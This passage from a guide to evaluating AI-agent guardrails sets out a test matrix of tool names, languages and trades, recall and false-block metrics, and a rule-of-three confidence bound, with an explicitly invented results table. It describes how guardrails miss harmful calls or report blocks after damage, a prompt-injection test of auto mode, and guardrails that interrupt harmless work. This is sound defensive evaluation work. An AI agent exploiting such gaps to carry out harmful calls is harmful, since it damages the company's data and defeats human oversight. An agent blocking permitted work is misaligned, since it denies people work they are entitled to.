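- Names: a plain verb, a synonym, an abbreviation and an uninformative name such as `job_17`.
- Languages: English, Spanish, German and Turkish.
- Trades: sales, warehousing and library work.

This gives 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 combinations. Each needs harmful calls and harmless ones that look as similar to them as possible, like the safe twins in the Caper test. The tester should run the calls on a copy of the company's systems and check whether the data changed, since a guardrail can report a block after the damage is done.

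For each cell, the company should report recall and the share of harmless calls that the system blocked or sent to a person. Here are some invented results.

| Cell | Harmful calls stopped | Highest plausible miss rate | Harmless calls interrupted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| `delete_record`, English, sales | 60 of 60 | 5% | 1 of 60 |
| `borrar_registro`, Spanish, sales | 60 of 60 | 5% | 9 of 60 |
| `weed_catalogue`, English, library | 20 of 20 | 15% | 0 of 20 |
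| LVORM, German, warehouse | 41 of 60 | Over 32% | 2 of 60 |

Overall recall is 181 of 200, or 90.5%, which hides the serious problem with LVORM. The Spanish tool has perfect recall but interrupts far too much harmless work.

The 5% and 15% figures come from a simple rule. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives

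*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Zero misses in 60 tests therefore means, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tests with no misses. The rule doesn't apply to a cell with any misses.

Running 60 harmful calls in all 240 cells would take 14,400 tests, plus as many harmless ones. That may be practical for permissions and allowlists, which software can check in moments, but it's expensive for a classifier and impossible for human reviewers. A smaller company could run one harmful call per cell, which gives 60 for each language. Zero misses in Spanish would put the upper bound on the average Spanish miss rate at about 5%, though one bad combination could easily go unnoticed. The company should run extra tests in the cells that cover its own tools and in those where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

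The limit is less certain when a test repeats the same scenarios. Anthropic commissioned a test of auto mode in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, asked for more independent confirmation. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. Treating all the attempts as independent gives a limit of 0.4%, but if repeats of a scenario tend to give the same result, the limit is closer to 3/72, or about 4%. Either limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

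The company should repeat the test whenever it adds a tool, edits its policy or changes the model. It should also hide some test cases from the people who tune the guardrails. Apollo Research did this with auto mode. On the hidden cases, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.
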